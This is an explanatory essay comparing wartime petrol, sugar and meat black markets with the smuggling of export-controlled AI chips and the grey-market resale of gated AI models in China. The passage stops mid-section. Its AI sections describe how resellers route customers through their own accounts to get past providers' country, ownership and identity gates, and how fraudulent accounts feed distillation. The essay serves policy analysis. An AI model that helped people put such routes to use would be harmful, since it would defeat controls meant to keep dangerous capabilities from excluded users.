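# Black markets in rationed goods as a precedent for the diversion of restricted AI chips and the resale of gated AI models

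## What do rationed goods, restricted chips and gated AI models have in common?

During the Second World War many governments limited how much petrol, food and clothing each person could buy, and some of these goods reached people who had no right to them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and some companies that build AI models restrict who may use them. Smugglers and resellers supply chips and access to models to customers whom the rules exclude. The wartime trade left court judgments, official estimates and several years' experience of enforcement, some of which may apply to AI chips and models.

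In October 1942 a magistrate in Christchurch, New Zealand, fined a 20-year-old £2 for buying petrol with coupons that carried a forged stamp. The young man said he had bought the coupons for two shillings each from "an unknown soldier". According to the Auckland Star's *Petrol Offences* (1942), a 17-year-old in court the same morning had used a coupon with an altered number, and the magistrate warned that he could start sending people to prison if such offences continued.

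A programmer in mainland China who wants to use the AI model Claude is in a comparable position today, because its American maker, Anthropic, does not sell there. The programmer can pay a reseller in yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app, and the reseller passes the programmer's requests to Anthropic through its own accounts. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found prices as low as a tenth of what Anthropic charges. The sellers hardly hide, and The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, by one occupant's account, six of about 30 tenants are in this business.

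### Rationing, diversion and leakage

Rationing means limiting by rule how much of a scarce good each buyer may have, usually by requiring coupons as well as money. A price ceiling is a legal maximum price, often set below what buyers would pay. Wartime governments tended to use the two together, since a ceiling keeps the price from rising enough to bring demand down to supply, so something else must decide who gets the goods. In the United States one agency, the Office of Price Administration (OPA), chose which goods to ration, set their ceiling prices and divided up the supply, as the National Park Service's *Rationing of Non-Food Items on the World War II Home Front* explains. Most drivers could buy two to four gallons of petrol a week, while doctors, mail carriers and others in critical jobs could buy more.

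Diversion is moving a controlled good out of its permitted channel to a buyer who is not entitled to it. Leakage is the share of a controlled supply that reaches people outside the permitted group, by any route. American Heritage's *Sorry No Gas* reports that the American black market in petrol peaked in the winter of 1943–44 at about 5 per cent of a civilian allocation of 50.4 million gallons a day, or about 2.5 million gallons. The Northern Advocate's *Petrol Blackmarket Greatest Racket Yet* (1944) gave the same 2.5 million figure in a report from Washington that March, so both numbers probably come from one official estimate.

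Leakage can happen without diversion. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) point out that companies can rent time on large groups of chips over the internet without importing any. A Chinese company can therefore use restricted chips that stay in a permitted country, and a count of smuggled hardware will not include this use.

A black market is trade that breaks the law where it takes place. For example, the filling station in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Davis v. United States* (1946) sold petrol without coupons and above the ceiling price, both misdemeanours. A grey market is trade outside the seller's authorised channels that is legal, tolerated or unclear in law where it takes place. Most resale of Claude in China is grey-market trade. It breaches a contract, Anthropic's terms of service. Chinese regulations also require AI services to file with the authorities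 and pass a security assessment, but Qian reports that most resellers skip these steps without punishment, although the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business. The Ministry of State Security has so far only warned developers. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), it told them in June 2026 that relay services could steal their accounts and spy on their devices, and advised them to choose authorised platforms.

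The same trade can include both black-market and gray-market dealings. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that some dealings in the resale network may involve credit card theft, while others only violate a provider's terms. Legality also depends on the country. Exporting a chip from the United States without the required licence breaks American law, whether or not its later sale is legal in China.

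### Why chips are scarce and what an API sells

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with a user's text to produce a reply. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. An AI accelerator is a chip that does many of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does fewer, more varied tasks. The American company Nvidia makes the best-known accelerators. Because chips differ in computing capacity, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100.

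Training a model means adjusting its weights, a little at a time, using enormous quantities of text. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, places OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, among models that take about 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. A chip that performs 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's older A100 achieves in practice, would need 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to train such a model. With 25,000 of these chips, about the number CSIS gives for GPT-4, training takes around 46 days, which is why it matters so much how many chips a single party holds.

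Producing one reply with a finished model takes less computation than training the model, but the computer has to go through the weights again for every few letters of output. The largest models do not fit into one chip's memory, and a popular service answers a huge number of people at once. A company can therefore be short of chips even if it never trains a model.

Most customers of AI companies own no accelerators and never hold a copy of the model. Their software sends requests to a model on the provider's computers through an API (application programming interface), and the provider bills by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Customers receive only the model's answers, which the provider can stop by closing the account, whereas a chip maker cannot shut off a chip it has already delivered. But the provider sees an account and an internet address that may not belong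 to the person who typed the question. Chinese developers use the term "transfer station" for a reseller's server that passes customers' requests to a model through accounts the reseller controls. To a provider such as Anthropic, the server appears to be the customer.

### The American chip rules, and the one that resembled a ration

An export control requires government permission before a good, technology or service goes to certain countries, people or uses. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, greatly expanded the licence requirements for AI chips bound for China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that covered nearly the whole world. BIS rescinded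 it that May under the Trump administration and published guidance on the warning signs of diversion. In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy for some earlier chips by starting to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The same month the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to bring remote use of chips under export control. By June 2026 the controls had also reached a model, Anthropic's newly released Fable 5, which the company temporarily withdrew worldwide in response, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*.

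The AI Diffusion Rule came closest of these measures to rationing, because it allocated quantities. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country, from India and Switzerland to Yemen, got a fixed allocation of 49,901 H100-equivalents to last through 2027. CSIS put the cost of that many H100s at about $1.25 billion.

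Small orders, up to 1,699 H100-equivalents, needed no licence and did not count against the allocation. A company from a middle-tier country that met strict security conditions could apply for up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. Petrol rationing in the United States was similar, with a basic allowance for all drivers and a larger one for those who met the authorities' requirements.

The rule limited total computing power, so a country gained no extra capacity by waiting for better chips. CSIS calculates that the standard allocation would have covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,000 of the newer GB300. The ration was fixed, but it shrank relative to what companies in the top tier could build.

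The Diffusion Rule had a different purpose from petrol rationing. The OPA wanted to share out a short supply fairly and hold down inflation. The Diffusion Rule set no price ceiling, and CSIS described it as an admission that the United States could not police every shipment. If middle-tier countries held fewer spare chips, fewer could be sent on to China. The rule was also meant to keep the middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier in AI. BIS withdrew it on the grounds that it might harm American innovation and relations with partner countries. The caps never came into force, so no one can say how rationed chips would have been diverted.

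### Four gates in front of a model

Gated access means offering an AI model only to users who meet certain conditions. The oldest condition is the user's country. Anthropic's terms exclude China, among other places, and OpenAI also bars customers in countries that the United States regards as adversaries.

Under country-based rules, a Chinese company could still open an account through a subsidiary abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the restrictions to any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation itself operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to help build competing models.

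In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some customers to verify their identity with a government photo ID and a live picture of their face. The co-founder of a Beijing start-up told The Information that he lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week of the announcement, though he did not know whether the new policy was the cause. Within days he had moved to OpenAI's equivalent, which did not ask for identification. An identity check of this kind, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC), establishes who opened an account but not who uses it afterwards.

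The strictest gate is invitation, where the provider chooses each customer and the public cannot sign up. It suits a model that the provider considers too dangerous for general sale, and it reduces the number of accounts the provider has to watch from millions to perhaps a few hundred.

### Controllers, buyers and go-betweens

Petrol coupons, restricted AI chips and Claude accounts all involve people in much the same roles, though the goods themselves have little in common. A controller decides who may have the good. Some buyers are entitled to it, others are not but will pay for it, and intermediaries can connect the second group to the supply.

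| | Wartime petrol (US) | AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | OPA and its local boards | BIS | The company that runs the model, and lately the US government as well |
| Entitled buyers | Drivers, up to their ration | Buyers in permitted countries and holders of licences | Customers who pass the provider's gates |
| Excluded buyers who will pay | Drivers who want more than their ration | Companies in China | Developers, students and companies in China |
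| Intermediaries | Coupon thieves, forgers, filling stations | Front companies, freight forwarders | Account merchants, transfer stations |

The table's entry for excluded buyers fits petrol rationing a little awkwardly. Nearly every American driver in 1943 had a right to some petrol, so the excluded buyer was usually someone who wanted more than their ration. A Chinese laboratory that wants Nvidia's newest chips, by contrast, has no allowance.

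Excluded buyers can occasionally supply themselves. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Forged Petrol Coupons* (1939) reported that a 25-year-old compositor in Wellington printed two petrol coupons for himself because he could not get any for a car registered in his mother's name. But few motorists worked for a printer, and buyers cannot make their own H100s. Most need a go-between, often someone with a legitimate place in the supply chain. In *Evans v. Bowles* (District Court, W.D. Pennsylvania, 1945), a petrol dealer had given his supplier a sheet of fifty counterfeit ration stamps. He suggested that various customers must have brought them in loose, mistakenly believing they no longer needed their ration books. The judge found this "too great a strain upon credulity" and upheld the dealer's suspension.

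New rules bring new intermediaries. American prosecutors allege that two Chinese nationals used a Californian company, ALX Solutions, to ship restricted chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. Morrison Foerster note that its founders set it up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for those chips. The work of reselling Claude is more divided. Qian found that almost no one runs the whole chain from registering accounts to supplying the final customer, so when Anthropic shuts down one operator, the suppliers upstream can soon equip another.

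### Keeping leakage small, or preventing any leak

A controller may want to keep the total amount that leaks small, or to prevent any from reaching a particular kind of user. A system can achieve one aim and fail at the other, so each needs its own measure of success.

Petrol rationing was mainly meant to save tyres by reducing total driving, because Japan had cut off most of America's rubber. The OPA could achieve this without stopping every motorist who cheated. According to American Heritage, civilian consumption fell from 18.0 billion gallons to 14.4 billion in 1942 and by another fifth in 1943, despite forged and stolen coupons.

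Chip controls are also mostly concerned with quantity. At the rate assumed above, a hundred smuggled A100s would take over 30 years to train a model of GPT-4's class, whereas 25,000 would be a serious loss. Tang and Tran complain that the US government has never settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape how it develops, but all three aims are questions of quantity. The exception is a rule meant to keep a particular weapons laboratory from running an existing model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a single smuggled crate could be enough to defeat such a rule.

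Restrictions on gated models serve both aims. One of Anthropic's worries is distillation, the training of one AI model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Distillation requires a large number of outputs, and Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a single network behind such a campaign had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Reducing the volume of resale makes distillation slower and more expensive, even if some of the trade survives. The other worry is a person who wants help with a biological weapon and might need only a few conversations to get it. Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly use structurally the same methods that a Chinese programmer uses to get around the gates.

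Suppose that a gate stops 95 of every 100 attempts. The share that gets through is about the same as in the worst winter of American petrol rationing, which still saved tyres. But if 20 dangerous people each try once, and their chances are independent, the probability that all of them fail is only 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. Even this figure overstates the protection, because people can try again and a reseller who has found a way in will sell access to any number of customers. A provider might close half the transfer stations in China and hardly change one determined buyer's chance of getting access.

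## How did wartime rationing work, and where did it leak?

The OPA could detect leakage because it made dealers, like households, hand over coupons as well as money for rationed goods. If a shop's coupons did not match its deliveries, some goods or coupons were unaccounted for.

The Office of Price Administration's *Rationing in World War II* (1946) describes four rationing schemes. Consumers got equal shares of sugar, coffee and shoes, with each coupon good for a stated quantity. Canned food, meat and fats were rationed by points, which a household could divide among a group of foods as it liked. Coupons for petrol and fuel oil varied with need, and anyone who wanted a tyre, a car or a typewriter had to apply for a certificate to buy that item. Rationed goods made up about a seventh of all consumer spending, according to the Independent Institute, an American think tank.

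### Goods down, coupons up

Under the points scheme, buyers needed points as well as money, and the OPA had to guess how many points each food should require. In spring 1943, Time magazine reported that each person had 48 points a month, in blue stamps, for canned and dried food, and would soon have another 64, in red stamps, for meat, cheese and fats. Prunes came under the scheme that March, and the OPA first set them at 20 points a pound. Few people bought them, so the OPA cut the requirement to 12, but even then one wholesaler in the East had 2.5 million pounds of prunes and no buyers.

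A packer sold a pound of prunes to a wholesaler, who sold it to a grocer, who sold it to a household. The stamps travelled back up the chain. The household gave the grocer 12 points in blue stamps. The grocer stuck them on a gummed sheet with the rest of the week's stamps and gave them to the wholesaler in return for new stock. The wholesaler passed them to the packer, and the packer surrendered them to the OPA, which called this process "flowback".

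The Office of Price Administration's *OPA Is Our Battle Line* (1943), a handbook for its own staff, explains why grocers and their suppliers had to pass stamps all the way back up the supply chain. A grocer who could restock for money alone would have had no reason to ask his customers for stamps. Under flowback, he could not replace a pound of prunes he had sold without stamps. The stamps also directed supplies to the shops where people had spent their points, so a grocer could not get more than his customers' share simply by paying more.

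Every person in the country, including babies, had a ration book, so each edition required about 130 million copies. Schoolteachers registered the public and handed out many of the books. Some 5,600 local boards handled rations that depended on need, and by June 1945 they relied on more than 100,000 volunteers and about 27,000 paid staff. Board members often judged need from what applicants showed them. Dishman recounts in *The Coupon Craze of the 1940s* that the office in Royal Oak, Michigan, recorded visits from a mother who brought her barefoot child to ask for a shoe coupon and a man who hauled in his burst tyre.

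### Ration banking

Local boards had to count the bundles of stamps and coupons that dealers brought in and give them certificates of larger value in exchange, and the volume soon became too much for them. According to Time, in the autumn of 1942, before the points scheme began, Americans were already spending 130 million sugar stamps a month, and drivers on the eastern seaboard 150 million petrol coupons. The OPA tried an alternative, based on an English idea, with about 4,000 sugar and petrol businesses around Albany, New York, and extended it to the whole country in January 1943.

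Under ration banking, a dealer opened an account at an ordinary bank and deposited coupons instead of dollars. Suppose a grocer has sold 100 pounds of prunes at 12 points each. He deposits coupons worth 1,200 points and writes a ration cheque for 1,200 points to his wholesaler. The wholesaler deposits the cheque in his own ration account and writes another to the packer. The coupons go no further than the grocer's bank. Households had no accounts and kept using coupons.

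In the spring of 1943, about 15,000 banks held more than a million of these accounts. Time expected them to handle about 14 billion points a month, on 3.5 billion stamps. That is close to the entire national allowance of 14.6 billion points (112 each for 130 million people). Eight months into the scheme, Time reported 17,000 banks and about 18 billion points a month. The OPA was paying the banks about $12 million a year, but most were still losing money on the work.

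Stamps were often counted roughly. In Philadelphia the OPA failed to supply enough gummed sheets, so wholesalers' salesmen brought back loose stamps in their pockets and tipped them into bushel baskets, which the bank passed on to the OPA. According to the staff handbook, trained tellers would catch false and miscounted coupons, but they could hardly examine every stamp in a basket. At first the banks also destroyed stamps after crediting them, so forgeries could not be identified later. As forgeries multiplied, the OPA had banks send their stamps to verification centres in its eight regional offices, where inspectors looked for counterfeit and stolen ones.

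### What ten missing coupons reveal

Petrol makes the accounting easy to follow, because a filling station sells one product from tanks of known size. Under the Office of Price Administration's *Mileage Rationing* order of late 1942, each dealer registered the capacity of his tanks and the amount of petrol in them, and the local board gave him "inventory coupons" for the unfilled capacity. A dealer with room for 1,000 gallons and 600 in stock got coupons for 400. Every lawful sale then exchanged a gallon of petrol for a gallon's worth of coupons, so his petrol and coupons should always have added up to 1,000 gallons.

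A smaller station might receive 100 units, sell them all and surrender coupons for only 90. The table compares this station with an honest one, and with the same station after the dealer has bought some forged coupons.

| | Sold for genuine coupons | Sold without coupons | Forged coupons added | Coupons surrendered | Shortfall against 100 received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest dealer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
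| Dealer who sells ten units without coupons | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| The same dealer with forged coupons | 90 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The second row shows an inspector how much petrol is missing and from which station, but not why. Petrol evaporates and spills, and the OPA let dealers certify these losses and receive coupons to replace them. A dishonest dealer could therefore report illegal sales as accidental losses. An inspector would have to judge whether a station was likely to lose ten units in a hundred by accident.

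Even if no inspector visits, the dealer's next delivery shrinks, because coupons for 90 units buy only 90 units. If he keeps selling a tenth of each delivery without coupons, the next is 81 units, then 73, and the eighth is only 48. He can do this for a few friends, but he cannot build a business on it unless he finds coupons somewhere else. American Heritage describes filling stations that bought "hot" coupons, stolen or forged, to cover this kind of shortfall.

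With ten forged coupons, the dealer's surrendered total is back to 100. His supplier sees nothing unusual, and neither does the bank unless a teller spots the forgeries. The extra ten units could still show up in the national total if people redeemed coupons for more petrol than the OPA had authorized, but unused rations can hide them. Suppose the OPA issues coupons for 1,000 units and drivers leave 30 unspent. Ten forgeries then raise the number redeemed from 970 to 980, which is still below 1,000, so the totals don't reveal that someone has burned ten units of petrol to which nobody was entitled.

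The OPA printed its coupons on special paper with phosphorescent ink, visible only under an ultraviolet lamp, and its 1946 account maintains that counterfeiters never managed to copy it. But pump attendants had no such lamp, and a dealer who had knowingly bought forgeries had no reason to check them. Stolen coupons would pass the lamp test anyway because they were genuine, so catching them required knowing which coupons were missing. The OPA eventually put serial numbers on the coupons for its larger petrol rations so that it could trace stolen and forged ones, according to Automobile and American Life's *The Black Market* (2015).

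### The A, B, C and X petrol rations

Petrol rationing was an early form of tiered access, with each tier given a letter. The A ration went to every private car owner who applied, and in the national scheme of December 1942 it started at four gallons a week. The B ration was mainly for people with a longer drive to work. The C ration was for driving that the OPA considered essential to the war or to public welfare. In an earlier scheme, which began in May 1942 and covered only the eastern states, an X card let its holder buy unlimited petrol. Each car carried its letter on the windscreen, and according to the National Park Service, attendants checked that the sticker and number plate matched the coupons before filling the tank.

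The OPA's *Mileage Rationing* order treated the A ration as covering 150 miles a month of driving for work. An applicant who needed more had to show the rationing board that at least four people would share the car, or that sharing was impractical and no bus or train would do. Each passenger signed the form, and at any plant with more than 100 workers, the official who organised transport had to certify it too. The board could then allow up to 470 miles a month.

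Every B book was good for the same amount of gasoline, so a driver's extra monthly ration depended on how long the book had to last. A driver allowed 230 miles a month, 80 more than the A ration covered, got a book valid for twelve months. A driver allowed 470 miles, 320 more than the A ration covered, got one valid for three. Both books covered 960 extra miles, or 64 gallons at the 15 miles per gallon that the order assumed for every car. The OPA could therefore print one standard book, and the board only had to fill in the date.

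Above 470 miles, a board could allow only "preferred mileage", meaning driving for a purpose on a long list. Midwives, farm vets and embalmers could have it for their visits. The list included newspaper deliveries but not magazine deliveries. The board calculated how many coupons each of these drivers needed for three months and removed the rest from the C book before issuing it.

According to American Heritage, about half of America's car owners ended up with a B or C ration, and the great majority of them were entitled to it. The simplest way to get a larger ration than one was entitled to was to exaggerate one's need. Local boards were good at catching this, because it is hard to lie to a neighbour about one's commute. A woman in Dunkirk, New York, wrote to her board asking it to refuse her husband a B sticker because he only wanted it "to go out with other women". But neighbours also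 do each other favours. The Office of Price Administration's *Gasoline Rationing Regulations* of July 1942 barred officials from deciding cases that involved their relatives or business connections, but did not mention friends.

Some people got the rules changed instead. When 200 members of Congress applied for X cards in 1942, all of them received one. *The Veterans Gas Ration* (Riker, 1952), a case study of the OPA's petrol branch, counts about 25 special categories that the agency added to the basic tiers. Most had a reasonable connection to the war or to some civilian need. A handful came from political pressure, including one that the OPA wrote for a single man, a friend of an important supporter in Congress. One of the agency's lawyers objected to such "leakages", although drivers who used these categories were buying their petrol legally.

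The boards could also bend the rules themselves. Each had a quota of "hardship" rations for unusual cases, and in 1945 many boards used it to give petrol to newly discharged soldiers, for whom Washington had refused a special ration. Board members found it painful to turn these men away. Neighbouring boards that had no hardship petrol to spare then got bad publicity for being mean. The OPA gave in and created a veterans' ration on 3 August 1945, less than two weeks before petrol rationing ended.

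A board could check why a driver wanted petrol, but it had little control over where he drove once he had it. In January 1943 the OPA tried to control this too, by banning all pleasure driving in the East, regardless of which ration sticker a car carried. Inspectors stopped people on their way to concerts and ball games. Chester Bowles, who then ran rationing in Connecticut and later headed the OPA, thought the ban was impossible to enforce, and the agency dropped it that September. A company that approves a customer to use an AI model for a stated purpose has a similar problem today, although it can read the customer's requests.

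### Overcharging and its disguises

A grocer who overcharged for prunes but collected the right number of points still had a correct coupon account. If his invoices showed the real price, an inspector could catch him by comparing them with the ceiling price. A more careful seller recorded the legal price and took the difference in cash. The coupon system could not detect this kind of violation, which occurred among wholesalers and manufacturers as well as shopkeepers. The OPA surveyed shops and invited the public to complain, but a customer who had willingly paid extra for a scarce steak had little reason to report the butcher.

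Tie-in sales raised what buyers paid for a scarce item without changing its listed price. The seller would sell the item only if the buyer also bought something that was hard to sell. A grocer who wanted butter, for example, might also have to buy a case of pickles. Both items appeared on the invoice at legal prices, so an inspector who saw only the paperwork would have to notice that butter and pickles were sold together unusually often.

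A seller could also cut the quality while charging the same price. A butcher might leave more bone and fat on a joint, or sell a lower grade of beef as a higher one. The customer handed over the correct money and points but got less or worse meat, and the evidence was gone once the meat was eaten.

### Coupons in the wrong hands

Sales without coupons, mostly by retailers obliging favoured customers, caused the shortfall in the table above. Drivers committed a milder violation by using coupons that friends or relatives did not need. Rations were not transferable, but most attendants ignored the rule. American Heritage calls the practice relatively harmless because it did not change the amount of petrol the government had set aside for civilians. It was still a small leak, because drivers burned petrol that would otherwise have stayed in the station's tank, and it did not show up in dealers'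 accounts.

In the first eighteen months of petrol rationing, thieves robbed local boards 650 times and took coupons for 300 million gallons, an average of about 460,000 gallons a robbery. The thefts were this large because the OPA had sent out far too many coupons. Investigators found boards with five, ten or twenty years' supply, and one with enough for 137 years. Many boards also had lax security, although Dishman notes that some kept their coupons in vaults. A board could report what it lost in a break-in, but if a bribed employee removed a few coupon books at a time, there might be no record of the loss until someone counted the stock.

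Forgers needed a printing press and a way to distribute the coupons, so forgery was more often the business of organised crime. In March 1944 the Boston police arrested members of Detroit's Purple Gang with 26,000 forged A coupons sewn into the linings of their overcoats. Forgers preferred to sell in bulk to filling stations rather than to individual drivers. Late in 1944 the OPA was finding forged coupons worth an average of 1.5 million gallons a week, and presumably missing many more. When a forged coupon reached a verification centre with a record of who had deposited it, inspectors could trace it to the dealer, even if they could no longer find the printer.

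As much petrol may have leaked through the boards' generosity as through crime. In the spring of 1945 civilians were using about 40,000 barrels (1.7 million gallons) a day more than their quota, according to Riker. The excess had been about twice that at its worst the previous autumn, more than the estimated 2.5 million gallons a day that the black market handled at its peak. The two figures may overlap, since some of the excess probably came from forged coupons. But the petrol branch responded by pressing the boards to review the B and C rations they had issued, so it clearly thought they were a large part of the problem. These coupons were genuine and held by the people named on the forms, so an auditor could find the error only by rereading the applications and disagreeing with the board.

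### Meat that never entered the system

Most of the leaks described so far began with goods inside the controlled channel, but meat could bypass it altogether. Large packing plants worked under federal inspection, kept detailed books and had to reserve part of their output for the army. A farmer or a small local slaughterer could kill a steer without any of this, and a trucker could deliver the carcass to a butcher at night.

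The butcher then had meat that he had not needed points to buy. He could sell it without collecting points from his customers, and his books would still balance because they showed neither the purchase nor the sale. If he did collect points, he was even better off, since he could use them to order more meat from a legitimate supplier. The closest thing to a record was a drop in the number of cattle reaching inspected plants, which might suggest that animals were going elsewhere but could not show who was getting them.

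*Black Markets during World War II* describes illegal meat dealers who operated behind lawful businesses, while experienced criminals dominated the illegal petrol trade. A filling station could get petrol from its usual supplier and needed only forged or stolen coupons, which criminals could provide. Illegal meat required an animal and places to slaughter and hang it, which farmers and butchers already had.

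### Britain's registered customers

Britain started rationing food in January 1940. For meat, bacon, butter, sugar and cheese, each person registered with a particular shop by handing in a counterfoil from their ration book, according to the Ministry of Food's 1949 booklet *Rationing in the United Kingdom*. The shop sent the counterfoils to the local Food Office, which could then count each shop's customers for each food and plan supplies accordingly, so shopkeepers didn't have to collect coupons to restock these foods. A grocer with 300 registered customers could expect roughly enough butter for all of them.

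British coupons had a narrower purpose than American ones, which was to stop customers from claiming the same ration twice. Shopkeepers originally cut them out, but shops were short of staff, so the Ministry let them cross the coupons through in ink instead. It also declared loose coupons invalid, which removed most of the reason to steal them. An American filling station could order petrol with loose coupons from any source, but a British grocer's butter allocation depended on how many customers he had, so extra coupons were no use to him.

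Registration made it hard for dissatisfied customers to switch shops. Until September 1946, most people could change their grocer or butcher only during a general re-registration. The records also went out of date. When people moved or died, a shop that still had them on its list could keep receiving their rations, and no shortfall would reveal it. The Ministry made everyone register again in most years to remove these outdated entries.

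The method also worked badly for foods that people bought irregularly. In December 1941 the Ministry introduced points for canned meat, fish and beans, which customers could spend at any shop that had them. Shopkeepers did have to cut out these coupons, because the number they handed in determined how much they could reorder. From 1942 shops received soap in proportion to what they had used in 1941, and they cancelled customers' coupons without collecting them. In 1945 the Ministry began to replace each shop's soap according to the coupons it had collected.

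Coupons were less useful to criminals, so more of the British trade was in the goods themselves. *Black Market Britain* (Roodhouse, 2013) describes producers, traders and professional criminals who supplied people with a little extra from under the counter or off the back of a lorry. Naylor (2015), in a review of the book, agrees with Roodhouse that most black marketeers were newcomers who took advantage of wartime openings, and adds that lorry drivers and dock workers had run theft rackets long before the war. Goods that disappeared from a lorry never reached the shop, so the loss appeared in the haulier's or wholesaler's records, if anywhere, and the grocer's register of customers was no help in finding it.

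Roodhouse separates this black market from a grey market of favours, swaps and small fiddles among people who knew each other. Naylor finds the boundary unclear, because Roodhouse counts paid favours as grey but also says that charging extra distinguished the black marketeer. The legal boundary was different. Under the Ministry's rules, a woman could give her neighbour part of her sugar ration if she had bought it lawfully for her own household, but if the neighbour gave her tea in exchange, both committed an offence.

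## What sets the price and size of a black market?

A dealer will sell a rationed good illegally if a buyer offers enough above the ceiling price to justify the risk of punishment. An ordinary supply-and-demand model is enough to explain this trade. Kenneth Boulding published a short note on the theory in 1947, and *The Theory of the Black Market* (Plumptre, 1947) developed the theory further.

### Forty sacks of sugar

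A hypothetical town receives 40 sacks of sugar a month for its 100 households, none of which wants more than one sack. The keenest household would pay almost $10, the next ten cents less, and so on down to nothing. The price at which households will buy Q sacks is therefore P = 10 − 0.1Q. At a ceiling price of $3, 70 households want a sack, so at least 30 of them must go without. Without the ceiling, sellers could raise the price to $6, at which only 40 households would still want a sack.

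Now suppose the government issues 40 coupons and lets people trade them. A household needs a coupon and $3 to buy a sack. If coupons sold for $2, a sack would cost $5 in total, 50 households would want one, and they would bid up the price of the 40 coupons. If coupons sold for $4, only 30 households would want sugar, and ten coupons would go unsold. The coupon price settles at $3, the difference between what the fortieth sack is worth to its buyer and the legal price of a sack.

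Thieves, forgers and overcharging grocers compete for the same $3 per sack if the government bans trade in coupons. That $3 is the difference between the $6 a household would pay for a sack and the $3 price ceiling. A household that has already paid $2 for a stolen coupon will give the grocer at most $1 above the ceiling.

### When an illegal sale pays

A grocer who sells a sack for $6 instead of the legal price of $3 gains $3. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and resources. In the simplest version, the grocer cares only about the average result, so he sells illegally if his gain exceeds the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty.

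If the penalty for selling sugar illegally is $100, a 2 per cent chance of punishment costs a seller $2 on average, which is less than his profit, so he sells. A 4 per cent chance costs him $4, which is more than his profit, so he refuses. The government can also deter him by supplying more sugar, which lowers the black-market price because the sixtieth household would pay only $4 for a sack.

| Sacks supplied | Value of the last sack | Gain from an illegal sale | 2% chance of a $100 penalty | 4% chance of a $100 penalty |
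|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $7 | $4 | Sells | Breaks even |
| 40 | $6 | $3 | Sells | Refuses |
| 60 | $4 | $1 | Refuses | Refuses |

Raising the ceiling to $5 would also cut the gain to $1 without any extra sugar, but every household would then pay more for its ration.

For this grocer, a 2 per cent chance of a $200 penalty is as bad as a 4 per cent chance of a $100 one. Becker points out that the government would then do best to catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily, since inspectors and courts cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. One practical limit is that a grocer cannot pay more than he owns.

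In Becker's model, only offenders who enjoy risk respond more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to the penalty. Judges have often held that the chance of punishment deters people more than its severity, and two studies that Becker cites, covering seven serious crimes in the American states, found that it usually did. But those crimes included robbery and car theft, and a shopkeeper with a business to lose may well be more cautious than a car thief, and so respond more to the penalty.

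Becker also asks how many offences a government should tolerate. Each further reduction costs more in police, trials and punishment, and at some point these costs exceed the harm it prevents. This reasoning is more useful to an agency that wants to keep total leakage small than to one that has to stop every sale to a particular kind of buyer, unless a single such sale would do enormous harm.

### Fining the seller or the buyer

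Suppose a household values a sack at $6 and a grocer could sell it legally for $3. Without penalties, both gain from a sale at any price in between. If the grocer faces an expected penalty of $2, he will not accept less than $5. If the household faces that penalty instead, it will not pay more than $4. Penalties on sellers therefore push the illegal price up, and penalties on buyers push it down. If both face an expected penalty of $2, there is no sale, because the grocer's minimum is higher than the household's maximum, although neither penalty alone would have prevented it.

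*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) applies the same reasoning to a field experiment on illegal sales of hake, a fish. One treatment made vendors more likely to be fined, and the other was an information campaign to discourage shoppers from buying. The theory predicts that both will reduce hake sales, but that enforcement will raise the price and the campaign will lower it. In markets that get both, the price could rise or fall.

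Officials therefore cannot tell from a rise in the illegal price alone whether enforcement is working. Sellers may be charging more because they fear punishment, in which case the quantity sold falls, or buyers may want more of the good, in which case it grows. So officials also need an estimate of the quantity sold.

Quintas's *Replanteamiento del problema de la formación del precio en el mercado negro*, a Spanish article on how black-market prices form, says that in practice governments mostly pursue sellers because they are easier to watch than buyers. In that case, the theory predicts high prices. Rothbard's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* predicts the same for goods that the law bans altogether, with stricter penalties making them scarcer and more expensive. Mark-ups on smuggled chips fit this pattern, but resold access to Claude, which sells for as little as a tenth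 of the official price, does not.

### When the sugar goes to the wrong households

The $6 figure depends on the sugar going to the 40 households willing to pay the most. Rationing rarely allocates goods that way. Suppose a lottery among the 70 interested households decides who may buy the legal sacks, and the winners may not resell them. Some of the households left without sugar would pay $9 or more.

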